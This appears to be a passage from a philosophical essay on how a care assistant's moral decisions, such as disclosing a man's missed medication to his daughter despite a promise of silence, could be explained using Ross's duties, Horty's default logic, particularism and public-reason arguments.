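The European provisions require an explanation of the procedure, the principles applied and the main elements of the decision, but none clearly requires moral reasons. The court's insistence on what was *actually* applied means that the explanation must faithfully describe how the result came about. The company could comply by telling the man that the log showed 72 hours without a critical drug and that his daughter was on file as a relative, without telling him why he should lose his privacy after missing the drug for that long.

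## How is commonsense moral reasoning structured?

European law lets a company explain an AI system's decision without giving moral reasons for it, though people give each other such reasons every day. If a woman misses lunch with a friend because she stopped to help at a car crash, she tells him so, and he understands without any theory of ethics. He also expects her to be sorry about missing lunch. Philosophers have tried to describe the reasoning that the two friends rely on, and logicians have since made parts of it precise enough to calculate with.

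### Ross's list of duties

Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, starts from how an ordinary person thinks about keeping a promise. Such a person usually keeps it simply because he made it, without working out whether doing so will have the best possible consequences. But he would break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident or help its victims.

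Ross thought that two simpler theories each got part of this wrong. Kant held that duties such as keeping promises may never be broken to relieve distress, which gives the wrong answer about the accident. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall, the "ideal utilitarians", held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Their theory gives the right answer about the accident but fails when two acts would do equal good. If Ross could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would keep the promise without hesitating, but on Moore's theory it wouldn't matter which he did. On this theory, other people matter only as possible beneficiaries, but they are also our friends, creditors and children, and the people we have made promises to.

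His own view is a form of pluralism, which means that it recognises several basic moral considerations and doesn't derive them all from one. He listed seven kinds of duty, without claiming that the list was complete:

- *fidelity*: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that people make by entering a conversation;
- *reparation*: making up for one's own wrongful acts;
- *gratitude*: returning services that others have done us;
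- *justice*: preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that doesn't match what people deserve;
- *beneficence*: making others better off;
- *self-improvement*: improving one's own character or understanding;
- *non-maleficence*: not injuring others, which Ross considered stricter than beneficence, since we don't think it right to steal from one person in order to give alms to another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists only five of these as basic, leaving out justice and self-improvement. It also explains how the basic duties combine to produce others. On Ross's view, for example, lying is wrong both because it injures the listener and because it breaks the implicit promise to speak truthfully. In the care example, fidelity is a reason to stay silent, while beneficence is a reason to tell the daughter.

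Ross called these *prima facie* duties and apologised for the phrase, which is misleading in two ways. First, "prima facie" is Latin for "at first sight", which wrongly suggests that the duty might be an illusion. The assistant's promise of silence is an objective fact, and it still counts against telling the daughter after any amount of reflection. Second, a prima facie duty is not strictly a duty, but a feature of an act that would settle what to do if nothing else of moral importance were present. An act can have several such features. Telling the daughter tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and tends to be right because it protects her father, and whether it is the assistant's actual duty depends on all of these features together. Many philosophers would now say "reason" where Ross said "prima facie duty".

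### Why Ross gave no fixed ranking

On Ross's view, some duties usually outweigh others. Keeping a promise normally comes before general benevolence, but gives way when the promise is fairly trivial and the good at stake is very great. A ranked list of duties couldn't settle such cases, because each requires comparing a particular promise with a particular good. Ross also denied that any principle takes us from the separate considerations to the verdict. He compared the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is. A reader can point to its fine and clumsy lines, but doesn't deduce an overall view from them. And since any act will probably affect many people in ways nobody foresees, our view of what we ought to do in a particular case is never more than a considered opinion. Ross ended with Aristotle's line "The decision rests with perception," as translated in the teaching notes *Ross'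 Theory of Prima Facie Duties*.

Even if the company just perceived that the danger mattered more, it can still explain its decision to a man who perceives otherwise. It can cite the kinds of facts found in Ross's own examples, such as how serious the danger was and how much the disclosure revealed. These facts don't prove the verdict, but the man can check them and argue that the company has missed a relevant fact.

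A harder problem arises when someone rejects the considerations themselves. Ross thought that a mature person who reflects on promising will find it self-evident that a promise creates a claim. He could offer no proof to readers who didn't, and asked them to reflect again. Whose convictions count is also unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Ross sometimes appeals to the "plain man" and sometimes to thoughtful, well-educated people, and that if the two differ, he can't so easily criticise rival theories for conflicting with what plain people think. A company that explains its decisions in Ross's terms faces the same difficulty whenever its clients disagree about family and privacy.

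### Two ways to defeat a reason

Ross mostly describes reasons that are outweighed by others, but a reason can also stop counting without being outweighed. The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction for beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts. A reason is *defeasible* if it supports a conclusion but further information can remove that support. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater undermines the link between the reason and its conclusion, and needn't support the opposite conclusion.

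*The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) illustrates the difference between rebutting and undercutting a statement with an example about a creature called Tweety. Eric says that Tweety is a bird. If a better observer says that Tweety isn't a bird, her statement rebuts his. If Rachael says that Eric can't tell birds from other things, she undercuts his statement, even if she has no idea what Tweety is.

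In their moral example of rebuttal, you have promised to meet Emma for lunch, but on the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. Your reason to rescue Max is stronger than your reason to meet Emma, so you should rescue him. If Emma instead rings to say you needn't come, she undercuts your reason to go to lunch, and you can stay away even if you have nothing better to do. You owe Emma an apology if you missed lunch to rescue Max, but not if she let you off.

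Undercutting can be less obvious than this. In an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, which Nair and Horty retell, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The teaching is excellent and the fees are high, and he fears that using a private school would weaken his support for public education. But he has promised his wife to consider only reasons that bear on their son's interests. The promise removes his worry about public education from the decision without favouring either school.

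Defeat can also be partial, and a defeater can itself be defeated. Learning that Eric has poor eyesight weakens his testimony without cancelling it. If Susan then shows that Rachael is the unreliable one, Eric's testimony counts again.

### Horty's default rules

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the logician John Horty offers a way to calculate how such reasons combine. He adapts a logic that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter developed for rules with exceptions. Unlike ordinary logic, Reiter's allows a new premise to remove a conclusion. For example, "Tweety is a bird" supports "Tweety flies" until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin.

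The system starts with three things: a set of facts, a set of *default rules* of the form "if X, then Y, unless something defeats it", and a *priority order* that ranks some of the rules above others. The order may leave two rules unranked. A *scenario* is a set of default rules that a reasoner might decide to act on. Horty tests a scenario by assuming its rules' conclusions, adding them to the facts, and classifying every default rule in the system:

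- A default is *triggered* if the facts and the assumed conclusions together imply its "if" part. That "if" part is then a reason for its conclusion.
- It is *conflicted* if they imply the opposite of its conclusion.
- It is *defeated* if another triggered default with higher priority supports the opposite conclusion.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is acceptable if it contains exactly the defaults that come out as binding when one assumes it. (Horty adds a condition to stop rules from supporting themselves in a circle, but it makes no difference in the care case.)

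Let P stand for "the assistant promised silence", R for "the missed doses put him at serious risk" and T for "the assistant tells his daughter". Default 1 is "if P, then not T", and default 2 is "if R, then T". The facts are P and R. If the company ranks default 2 above default 1, the calculation must test four scenarios.

| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
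| Neither default | 1 and 2 | none | 1 | 2 | No |
| Default 1 only | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | none | No |
| Default 2 only | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Both defaults | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | none | No |

In the third row, the reasoner assumes T. Both defaults are triggered because P and R are facts. Only default 2 is binding, because T contradicts the conclusion of default 1 and default 2 outranks default 1. That matches the scenario, so the assistant should tell the daughter. The promise is still a reason for silence, because default 1 is triggered even though it is not binding.

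Suppose the man has missed only a vitamin, which poses no risk. R is no longer a fact, so nothing triggers default 2, and its higher rank makes no difference. The only acceptable scenario contains default 1 alone, so the assistant should keep quiet.

If R is restored and the priority order is removed, assuming either default makes the other conflicted, but neither defeats the other because neither ranks higher. Each default therefore makes an acceptable scenario on its own. One scenario recommends silence and the other recommends telling, so the assistant faces a dilemma.

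*Deception.* Suppose the man got the promise by falsely telling the company that a nurse already checked his tablets every evening. Horty handles such cases with rules that exclude other rules. Default 3 is "if he obtained the promise by deceit, exclude default 1", and an excluded default can't be triggered. The only acceptable scenario now contains defaults 2 and 3, so the assistant should tell the daughter, even if nobody has ranked default 2 above default 1.

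The case where the man lied and is in no danger shows the difference between undercutting and rebutting. Default 3 excludes default 1 and nothing triggers default 2, so the rules give no reason either to tell or to keep quiet. His lie is not itself a reason to tell anyone about his health. A sensible designer would add a separate rule that protects his privacy with or without a promise, and his lie about the nurse wouldn't cancel that rule.

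Pollock held that an undercutter, such as evidence of deceit, must be at least as strong as the reason it undercuts. Horty drops that condition. If the company's only evidence of deceit is a neighbour's gossip, the promise might still count as a reason under Pollock's rule, while a system built on Horty's account would need some other safeguard, such as a rule that excludes gossip.

All four derivations take the facts as given. If the log is wrong, as in the case of the old packet, the program still derives T with no error in its logic. Ross discusses someone who does what seems right on partial knowledge but would have acted differently had he known more. Such a person may be blameless, but he didn't do the right act. The company should therefore describe the disclosure as a reasonable mistake rather than the right decision.

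### What to do with a dilemma

Thomason (2012), in his review of *Reasons as Defaults*, describes two ways to derive what the assistant ought to do from the two acceptable scenarios. On the first, it ought to do anything that at least one scenario supports. It therefore ought to tell the daughter and also ought not to, so it will fail to do something it ought to do either way. On the second, it ought to do only what both scenarios support. This avoids contradictory demands but does not settle whether to tell her. If a further default forbids lying to the daughter, though, both scenarios will contain it, so the assistant still ought not to claim that all is well, whether or not it tells her. Horty argues that both approaches are viable.

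Nair and Horty show that two reasonable-looking principles lead to absurd conclusions when obligations conflict. The first is that if one ought to do something, one ought to do whatever it entails. The second is that one may combine any two obligations that are consistent with each other. Their argument also applies to the care case. Suppose the assistant ought to tell the daughter and also ought not to tell her. By the first principle, it ought to tell her or post his records online, since telling her would satisfy that. By the second, it ought to tell her or post the records, and not tell her, which it can do only by posting the records. A system that accepts real moral conflicts has to restrict at least one of these principles.

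A missing ranking can also have different explanations. Sartre described a student in wartime France who was torn between joining the Free French and staying to look after his mother, and country and family may be impossible to compare. Someone who has accidentally promised dinner tonight to each of two identical twins can compare the promises and finds them equal. Tossing a coin would be fair to the twins, but few people would accept the company tossing a coin over the father's health.

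### Where the ranking comes from

The calculation doesn't explain why the danger outranks the promise, because someone put that ranking into it. If the company always ranked beneficence above fidelity, it would be using the fixed order that Ross rejected, and the assistant would break promises for small benefits.

Horty's theory can avoid this because it lets priorities be conclusions too. A further default might be "if the drug is critical and the promise can be kept in most other respects, rank default 2 above default 1". The ranking then depends on the facts of the case, and the man can question the reasons for it. Pollock, by contrast, took the strength of each reason as fixed. Nair and Horty give some familiar grounds for ranking reasons: a rule about penguins takes precedence over a rule about birds because it is more specific, a meteorologist's forecast counts for more than a passer-by's,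 and a colonel's orders override a major's.

A more serious limitation of the priority order is that ranks can't be added together. In another of Nair and Horty's examples, Max has to decide whether to travel to a distant relative's wedding at a bad time of year. The inconvenience outweighs the pleasure of seeing his aunt Olive or his aunt Petunia alone, but seeing both would make the trip worthwhile. If Horty's rules compare the reasons one at a time, Max stays at home. A designer can add "seeing both aunts" as a separate reason with a higher rank, but then needs an account of how it relates to the other two. Simple addition doesn't work either, because reasons can interfere with each other. Two symptoms might each suggest a different disease that a drug would treat, but together suggest a third disease for which the drug is wrong. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of how reasons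 combine.

Suppose two missed days wouldn't justify telling the daughter, and neither would a message from her father mentioning that he feels breathless, but both together would. If the company names either as the deciding reason, it gives him a false idea of what would be enough next time.

### How general are moral reasons?

Default 1 treats every promise as counting in favour of keeping it. Ross thought the same about everything on his list. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy disagrees. He argues for what he calls *holism* about reasons, the view that a feature that favours an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or neither, depending on the occasion.

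In the care case, the news would frighten the daughter, which is usually a reason not to tell her. But if she tends to put off visits and only fright will make her come tonight, her fright seems to count in favour of telling her. One reply is that her fright is bad in both cases, and the visit it leads to is the reason to tell her. Dancy's opponents can often divide a reason in this way, so much of the dispute is about whether they always can.

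Holism is the main argument for *particularism*, the view that morality doesn't rest on principles. Dancy's version holds that good moral thinking in no way depends on a supply of principles, not that there are none. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, calls principles at best crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need.

Holism alone doesn't establish that much. In Horty's system, the promise is a reason if the man obtained it honestly but not if he lied, and the rules are the same in both cases. Thomason reports that Horty uses the theory to argue for a more moderate position than Dancy's. Particularists also have trouble explaining why promises seem more important than, say, shoelace colour, if either could be a reason in a suitable context. Some answer that promises are reasons by default and shoelace colour isn't. *Turning on Default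 Reasons* argues that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to stop particularism from "flattening the moral landscape".

Mark Lance and Margaret Little accept that the same feature can count against an action in one case and in favour of it in another, but they keep generalisations such as "defeasibly, lying is wrong". These describe how lying works in certain privileged conditions. Exceptions are common, but people understand them by seeing how they depart from those conditions. Bluffing at poker is harmless because the players have agreed to it, and they would not need to agree if deceiving people were normally fine. One difficulty with this approach is telling an exception from a counterexample. If carers often break a certain kind of promise, they may be meeting exceptional cases, or the promise may carry less weight than everyone supposed. Thomason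 raises this problem about how people learn default rules, and doubts that anyone has a good answer.

Väyrynen builds the exceptions into the principle, so that the principle itself has none. Under such a *hedged* principle, a feature counts for or against an action provided that the deeper basis for its counting is present. Suppose promises matter because they let people rely on one another on terms they have honestly agreed. Then a promise obtained by deceit lacks that basis and gives no reason to keep it.

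On all of these views, the company may cite its promise in an ordinary case. The views differ on what the company may cite when the man lied to get the promise and asks why the promise no longer counts.

- On Ross's view, promises always have weight, so the company has to say either that this was never a real promise or that it counted a little and lost.
- On Dancy's, the company may cite the lie and the other details of the case. It can't treat "promises obtained by deceit don't count" as an authority that settles the question, and the man shouldn't assume that a lie would have the same effect next time.
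- On Lance and Little's, it may cite the generalisation that promises count, but must explain how his promise departs from the normal kind.
- On Väyrynen's, it should state what makes promises matter and how the lie removed it.

Väyrynen's version requires the most from the company and gives the man the most basis for an objection. If he knows that promises matter because of honest agreement, he can argue that his lie was about something trivial and that the company would have promised anyway. The company can meet this standard without settling the philosophical dispute, as long as it can say what it thinks promises are for.

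### What the losing side is still owed

A moral reason can still matter after it has been rightly outweighed, and philosophers call what remains *moral residue*. Ross holds that people who break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress never stop recognising the duty to keep it. They feel compunction, though not shame, and think they should make it up to the person they let down.

The company's duty to the man must come from the promise itself. The promise gave him a claim to silence, and because the company had good reason not to honour that claim in full, it owes him something in its place, such as an apology and a prompt, honest account of what his daughter now knows. Ross's duty of reparation does not apply here, because he defined it as a response to a *wrongful* act, and breaking the promise was right.

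Horty's distinctions help show when there is a residue. A rebutted default is still triggered, so the promise still counts even though it is outweighed. Default 3 stops default 1 from being triggered, so a man who lied to get the promise has no grounds to complain when the assistant breaks it. The calculation produces an apology only if the designer adds default 4, "if the assistant promised silence and tells anyway, apologise." Default 2 has the assistant tell, which triggers default 4, and the acceptable scenario becomes defaults 2 and 4. Default 3 would then have to exclude default 4 as well, or the assistant would apologise to the man for breaking a promise he tricked it into making.

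The outweighed reason also affects *how* the assistant acts. The danger justifies telling the daughter about the missed doses, but it doesn't require telling her about his sleeping pills or his visits to a psychiatrist. The assistant should still keep its promise about those, because no competing reason applies to them. A system that discarded the promise once it was outweighed might send her the whole file.

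In a dilemma, whatever the assistant chooses leaves a moral residue, meaning that it still owes something to someone. If it tells the daughter, it owes her father an apology. If it keeps quiet and he collapses, it owes them both an explanation of why it didn't act on a danger it knew about.

### The five parts of an explanation

An explanation that follows this structure has five parts. All five belong to the earlier standard for a complete moral explanation, and the derivation shows where most of them come from.

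1. *The deciding reason* is the "if" part of the binding default: he had gone three days without a critical drug. If several reasons decided the matter only in combination, the explanation names them all.
2. *The reasons against* are those that were triggered and lost. The company had promised him silence. A reason that something cancelled goes in a separate sentence saying what cancelled it, because the man may want to dispute that fact.
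3. *Why the first prevailed* is the ground for the ranking. The danger was serious and soon, and the message revealed nothing beyond the missed doses. "Safety comes first" only restates the ranking.
4. *What would have reversed it* comes from running the derivation again with different facts. A missed vitamin would not have triggered default 2, and a nurse already on her way would have undercut the need to tell his daughter. Had he lied to get the promise, the result would have been the same and only the apology would have gone.
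5. *What is still owed* is the residue: the apology, and an account of exactly what his daughter was told.

The third part is the hardest to give honestly. If the company never ranked the two defaults and the program picked one of two acceptable scenarios, there was no reason why the danger prevailed. The company then has to tell the man that it found strong reasons on both sides, could not rank them, and chose to tell his daughter.

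## Why should explanations follow that structure?

The five-part form follows the way people ordinarily reason about promises and emergencies, but a company could reasonably ask why it should explain its program's decisions like that. It could send the man a list of the inputs that moved the program's score, or one number showing that telling his daughter did more good than harm. Either would be quicker to produce. The main argument against these shortcuts starts from what he needs to do with an explanation:

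1. An explanation of a moral decision to a layperson should let that person understand the decision, predict later ones and contest it.
2. People can do these things only through considerations that they recognise as reasons and facts that they can check.
3. For most people, those considerations are plural and defeasible: there are several of them, and other facts can outweigh or cancel each one.
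4. An explanation that hides this misstates what would have changed the decision.

So an explanation for laypeople should name the considerations on each side and show which of them lost, and why.

### What people need to do with an explanation

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) defines explaining an act as giving an audience information that lets it reach a justified understanding of the act. The information an audience needs depends on its goals. For example, someone who wants to copy a Lego model of Hogwarts needs to know how its builder put it together.

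The first premise includes understanding and contestation as well as prediction because prediction alone doesn't let people question a decision. One might object that most people just want a better result and don't care about understanding the old one. Some computer scientists defend *counterfactual explanations* on this ground. These name a change in the inputs that would have produced a different outcome, such as more money in the bank for someone refused a residence permit. Pamuk imagines a child-protection authority using them. Suppose a program rates a child as being at high risk, and the authority tells the parents that they could keep the child if they moved house. The parents can now predict what would change the result, and with so much at stake they will probably feel they have to move. But they can't question whether moving has anything to do with their child's safety. The explanation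 gives them a way to get the result they want, but it also gives the authority power over where they live.

The second premise rules out some simple explanations as well as complicated ones. Pamuk uses a distinction from the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas between a rule that is too complex to follow and a rule that people can follow but can't make sense of. A program that rated children by their parents' postcodes and shopping habits might use a very short rule. A mother could read the whole rule and still not see why her shopping should affect whether she keeps her child, so she would have no reasoning to argue against.

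But people can learn new concepts, so perhaps the company could teach the man the ones its program uses. He once had no idea what blood pressure was, and now he reads his own every morning. He learned about it because a doctor told him that high pressure can cause a stroke, which he already wanted to avoid. The company can likewise connect some unfamiliar inputs to reasons he already has. "Lights on at three in the morning" sounds like snooping until a nurse explains that people with failing hearts often can't breathe comfortably lying down.

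Teaching him a measure that *replaces* his reasons is harder. He could learn exactly how the company calculates a welfare score and still not see why that score should decide who hears about his health. The second premise should therefore be changed slightly, to say that people need considerations that they recognise as reasons, or can come to recognise as reasons from what they already care about.

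### Different moral outlooks

The third premise is about most people, but moral outlooks vary. The man may think a promise of secrecy is almost sacred, while his daughter thinks families shouldn't have secrets about illness at all. Some people believe that only consequences matter. Others recognise considerations missing from Ross's list, such as family honour.

Much of this variation is in how much weight people give each consideration, and the five-part form allows for that. The father and daughter can each find the consideration they care about in the same explanation and object to where it is ranked. The list of considerations isn't fixed either, so a company whose clients care about family honour can add it, though it would have to ask them first.

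A person who believes in a single principle also loses little from a plural explanation. If the daughter thinks that only consequences matter, she can read about the danger, the chance of a visit and her father's distress, and ignore the promise except for its effects. But if her father were given only a total for the consequences, he couldn't tell whether the promise counted or what the company would have done without it. This is a reason to prefer the plural form for a mixed audience, even if commonsense morality turns out to be mistaken. How many people reason like him is an empirical question.

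### A program with one principle

A harder objection to the fourth premise is that a program that follows a single principle can also list what would have reversed its choice. Suppose the assistant adds up expected gains and losses in welfare, on a scale where a heart crisis counts as a loss of 1,000 points. It estimates a 5% chance of a crisis this week, which would fall to 1% if the daughter knew and visited. That drop of four percentage points is an expected gain of 40 points. Her father's distress at being exposed counts as a loss of 25 points, so telling her has a net gain of 15 points.

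This assistant could truthfully say that it would have kept quiet if he had missed only a vitamin, or if a nurse had already been on her way. The five-part explanation lists the same two circumstances that would have changed the decision, so the explanation based on a single principle hasn't left anything out yet.

When he applies the list to a new case, he will probably go wrong by assuming that the promise itself counted against telling his daughter, as it would for most people. In this program, the promise matters only because he would be upset to learn that the assistant had broken it. If the assistant predicted that he would never find out, the 25 points would disappear and almost any benefit would justify telling her. For example, it would tell her about a missed tablet that added a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crisis, since removing that risk is worth one point.

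A longer list could include this case and would then mislead nobody, but a short one leaves gaps that the man may fill with his own moral views. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) similarly argues that counterfactual explanations can mislead the public about the normative features of a model. It recommends instead explaining an algorithm as a product designed for certain goals, with evidence of how well it achieves them. This is good advice for the welfare program. "The assistant does whatever it expects to produce the most welfare, and your privacy counts only as far as losing it upsets you" would help the man predict its behaviour better than a dozen examples would, and he could then object to the principle in whatever terms he liked.

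The fourth premise is therefore true only of some systems. If several independent considerations could each have changed a decision, an explanation that hides them misstates what the decision depended on. But if the decision depended on only one principle, listing the promise as a separate reason would be misleading.

### Comparing three letters to the man

The company might send the man any of three letters about the reply to his daughter.

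The first letter gives feature weights from SHAP, a tool that divides a model's score among its inputs. The score started at 0.20. Days missed added 0.41, the type of drug 0.22, the sender being a family member 0.12, and the wording of her message 0.09, while the promise of privacy subtracted 0.18. The total was 0.86, and the assistant tells a relative when the score is 0.80 or above.

If he took his tablets from an old packet, he can point out that the largest entry in the list rests on a mistake. He also learns that his daughter's wording affected the score, which a more polished letter might have left out. But he can't tell whether the assistant would have kept quiet if she had written more calmly. Subtracting the wording's 0.09 from the score gives 0.77, which is below the threshold, but SHAP averages an input's effect over many combinations of the others, so removing the wording might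 change the score by more or less than 0.09. An engineer would have to rerun the case to find out. He also can't learn from the list why her wording should count at all. If his daughter saw the list, she would mainly learn that alarming messages get more answers.

Philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation such a list is. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen argue that methods applied after a decision are supposed to give the reasons that led a system to its output but give, at most, reasons that might justify it. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* classes the results as causal explanations. On the view of reasons it discusses, a reason explanation has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective, and a black-box model has no such perspective because it has no recognisable concerns or beliefs. The paper warns that users who mistake these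 causal explanations for reasons may rely on them too much.

The second letter contains only "Expected welfare of telling your daughter: +15." He can't check any fact in it or predict what would happen if he missed two days of a different drug. If the company shows him the calculation, he can dispute the 5% risk and, more importantly, object that the company has treated his privacy as 25 points of distress. He can also see how close the decision was, which the other letters don't show so clearly. His daughter can tell from the figure that the program rated telling her as better than not telling her, but she still won't know what to conclude if it tells her nothing next month.

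The third letter uses the five-part form. It lets the man correct the log, argue that a nurse should come before a relative, expect a missed vitamin to stay private, and hold the company to its apology. His daughter should get a shorter version, limited to what she may know. If she reads that the assistant wrote to her because she could reach him that evening, she can reply that she has moved two hundred miles away. That removes one of the reasons for choosing her, and next time the assistant should contact someone else. Neither of the other letters would have prompted her to mention the move.

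*Argumentation* describes a socially useful explanation as one that gives the basic reasons for a conclusion, shows why that conclusion was chosen over opposing ones, and guides people on how to act afterwards. The list of weights gives some of the basic reasons, and the bare figure does almost none of these things. The five-part letter can do all three, but it is longer and takes judgement to write. Experiments are needed to find out whether people trust it more. It is also the easiest of the three letters to fake, because anyone who knows the facts of the case could write it without looking at the program.

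### From the explanation to the decision process

The argument supports the *weak conclusion* that an explanation of a moral decision should present several considerations and show how they defeated one another. This conclusion concerns only what the company tells people. A *strong conclusion* would be that the process that makes the decision must itself respond to several considerations in this way. It is easy to mistakenly infer the strong conclusion from the weak one, because a letter that lists several reasons sounds like a report of how somebody weighed them.

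But a company can satisfy the weak conclusion while using a program with a quite different structure. Suppose it runs the welfare program, and a panel of nurses and patients reviews every disclosure the next morning. The panel agrees with the reply to the daughter and sends the man a letter that justifies the reply in the five-part form, without claiming that the program reasoned that way.

Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that people who want decisions they can challenge should ask for justifiable algorithms rather than transparent ones. They would approve of the panel's letter, since the man can challenge every sentence of it. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* also doubts that a reason has to come from the decision-maker. The best explanation of a person's decision is sometimes a habit or social practice that they never noticed but that others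 can find by examining it.

The strong conclusion follows from the weak one only if explanations must be faithful to how the program made its decision. Suppose the letter says that the program counted the promise as a reason not to tell the daughter. That is true only if the promise itself counted as a reason in the program. In the welfare program, the promise mattered only through the man's distress, so the company would need a different program to send that letter truthfully.

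To meet this requirement, the program has to depend on the things the letter says the decision depended on, in the way the letter describes. It doesn't need to contain written rules or consider the promise first and the danger second. A neural network could pass if replays showed that releasing the assistant from its promise made it readier to tell, whether or not the man would find out, and that the other stated reasons also worked as described. A set of readable rules would fail if none mentioned the promise. Speith (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, suggests one way to meet the requirement by design, by basing a system's explanations on its own moral constraints. He mentions decision-making based on arguments as a promising method because it resembles one way people decide.

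The structure can also be in the person who uses the program, such as a nurse who makes the final decision and explains it herself. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) argues that a moral duty binds two people who could in principle swap places and who share the reasons behind it, as a loan applicant and a bank clerk could. A machine can't swap places with either of them, but a clerk who knows the considerations behind its recommendation can reject them or adopt them as her own. If she doesn't know them, she can tell the applicant only what the AI recommended.

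The first premise already requires some faithfulness, because it includes prediction. The panel's letter doesn't help people predict what the assistant will do next month, because the panel doesn't control the assistant. To make the letter useful for prediction, the company must either change the assistant so that it follows the stated considerations or have the panel approve messages before they go out.

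Some philosophers think this asks too much because people's own explanations are often unfaithful. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes the experiments behind this view. Researchers asked participants to choose the more attractive face from two photos, secretly switched the photos, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. On this basis, Zerilli proposes that a program's after-the-event explanations are good enough if they predict its behaviour no worse than people's explanations predict theirs.

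Peters replies that people often make their explanations true afterwards by acting on them, as when a carer tries to live up to what she has told her client. He calls this the *regulative* function of giving reasons, and AI explanation systems lack it. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems. His argument also suggests that if a company's program can't commit to the reasons given for its decisions, the company should make that commitment on the program's behalf.

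### Public reason

A separate argument for explaining decisions through ordinary moral considerations comes from political philosophy and concerns power. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) starts from a dilemma about whose standards should decide whether a justification is good enough. If a bank can judge its credit-scoring system by its own standards, accountability becomes a formality, but if every refused applicant's standards prevail, someone with unusual enough views could veto even an accurate and careful decision.

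His solution is *public reason*, the idea that rules and decisions imposed on everyone need a justification that all reasonable people could accept, even if they disagree about religion or morality. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Estlund, even if the Pope really knew God's will, it wouldn't be permissible to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

The doctrines that only total welfare matters and that nobody may ever break a promise are similarly controversial. People who disagree about these doctrines can still agree that a promise counts for something and that a danger to life counts for a lot. A company whose clients hold many different moral views therefore has reason to cite the promise and the danger and leave out the theories. Binns doesn't go this far. His examples of shared principles are political, such as equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity,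 and he avoids committing to a particular version of public reason. The argument also can't settle how to rank the two considerations, because reasonable people may agree that both matter and still disagree about which should have taken priority.

Public reason restricts complaints as well as justifications. Binns imagines a tenant whom landlords used to favour for his religion, until someone removed that bias from the data used to score applicants. He can't complain about losing an advantage that he couldn't justify to others. Similarly, the man can object that his health is private, but not that his daughter, as a woman, has no business knowing men's affairs. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2025) extends the requirement of public justification to critics who call an algorithm biased, because they too are making moral demands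 on other people.

It isn't obvious that any of this applies to an assistant in one man's flat. Binns notes that governments may rightly face stricter standards than private companies. Lazar's argument applies to those who *govern*, that is, who settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. A health service that installed the assistant in forty thousand homes would be governing, since it would decide for all those families when relatives hear about an illness. On Lazar's view, it would owe the whole political community an explanation that let any reasonably competent member work out whether it was governing legitimately and with proper authority.

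According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar thinks those who use computers to govern must show not only their decision rules but also that their training data is appropriate evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system can make the right decisions *for the right reasons*. This last condition again requires faithful explanations, because a justification written afterwards by someone else can't establish the system's reasons. Jocelyn Maclure also defends explanations on democratic grounds, but puts more weight on institutions. As Peters reports, Maclure argues that judicial norms and social checks can make up for the limits of individual human minds, and that automated decisions lack this support.

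*Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examines the claim that medical AI must be explainable to be legitimate. One objection is that public reason may require only reasons for *permitting* a system. A regulator could publicly defend an opaque program for reading heart scans by citing its test results, without explaining any single reading. This seems right for predictions, but test results can't justify the assistant's threshold for breaking a confidence. To defend that threshold, the regulator would have to discuss privacy, safety and trust, so its defence would still include several competing considerations, even if no client ever received an explanation of a particular decision.

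Pamuk criticises both Binns and Lazar for leaving too little to politics. She thinks a standard that no reasonable person could reject leaves citizens to receive justifications rather than argue about them. Her example is the algorithm that the British government used to assign A-level grades after the pandemic cancelled the exams. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Advice on how to get a better grade would only have led those students to work harder under the same method. It was more useful for the government to explain that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, because people could then see who had lost out as a result. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. Yet Pamuk argues that the algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and broke no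 law, so it met the procedural standards that she attributes to Lazar.

She thinks officials should justify the whole system in public, including its goals, trade-offs and effects on different groups. For the care assistant, they might say how many needless disclosures they expect for each crisis prevented, and why they find that acceptable. Citizens could then reject the trade-off, even if every letter to a client was faultless.

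### Can several unranked reasons justify anything?

If nobody fixes the ranking in advance, a company could defend whatever its program did. When the assistant tells the daughter, the company writes that the danger outweighed the promise, but it could have written the opposite if the assistant had kept quiet. Both letters would follow the five-part form and cite real considerations. A program that calculates total welfare at least produces a figure that can contradict the company's defense.

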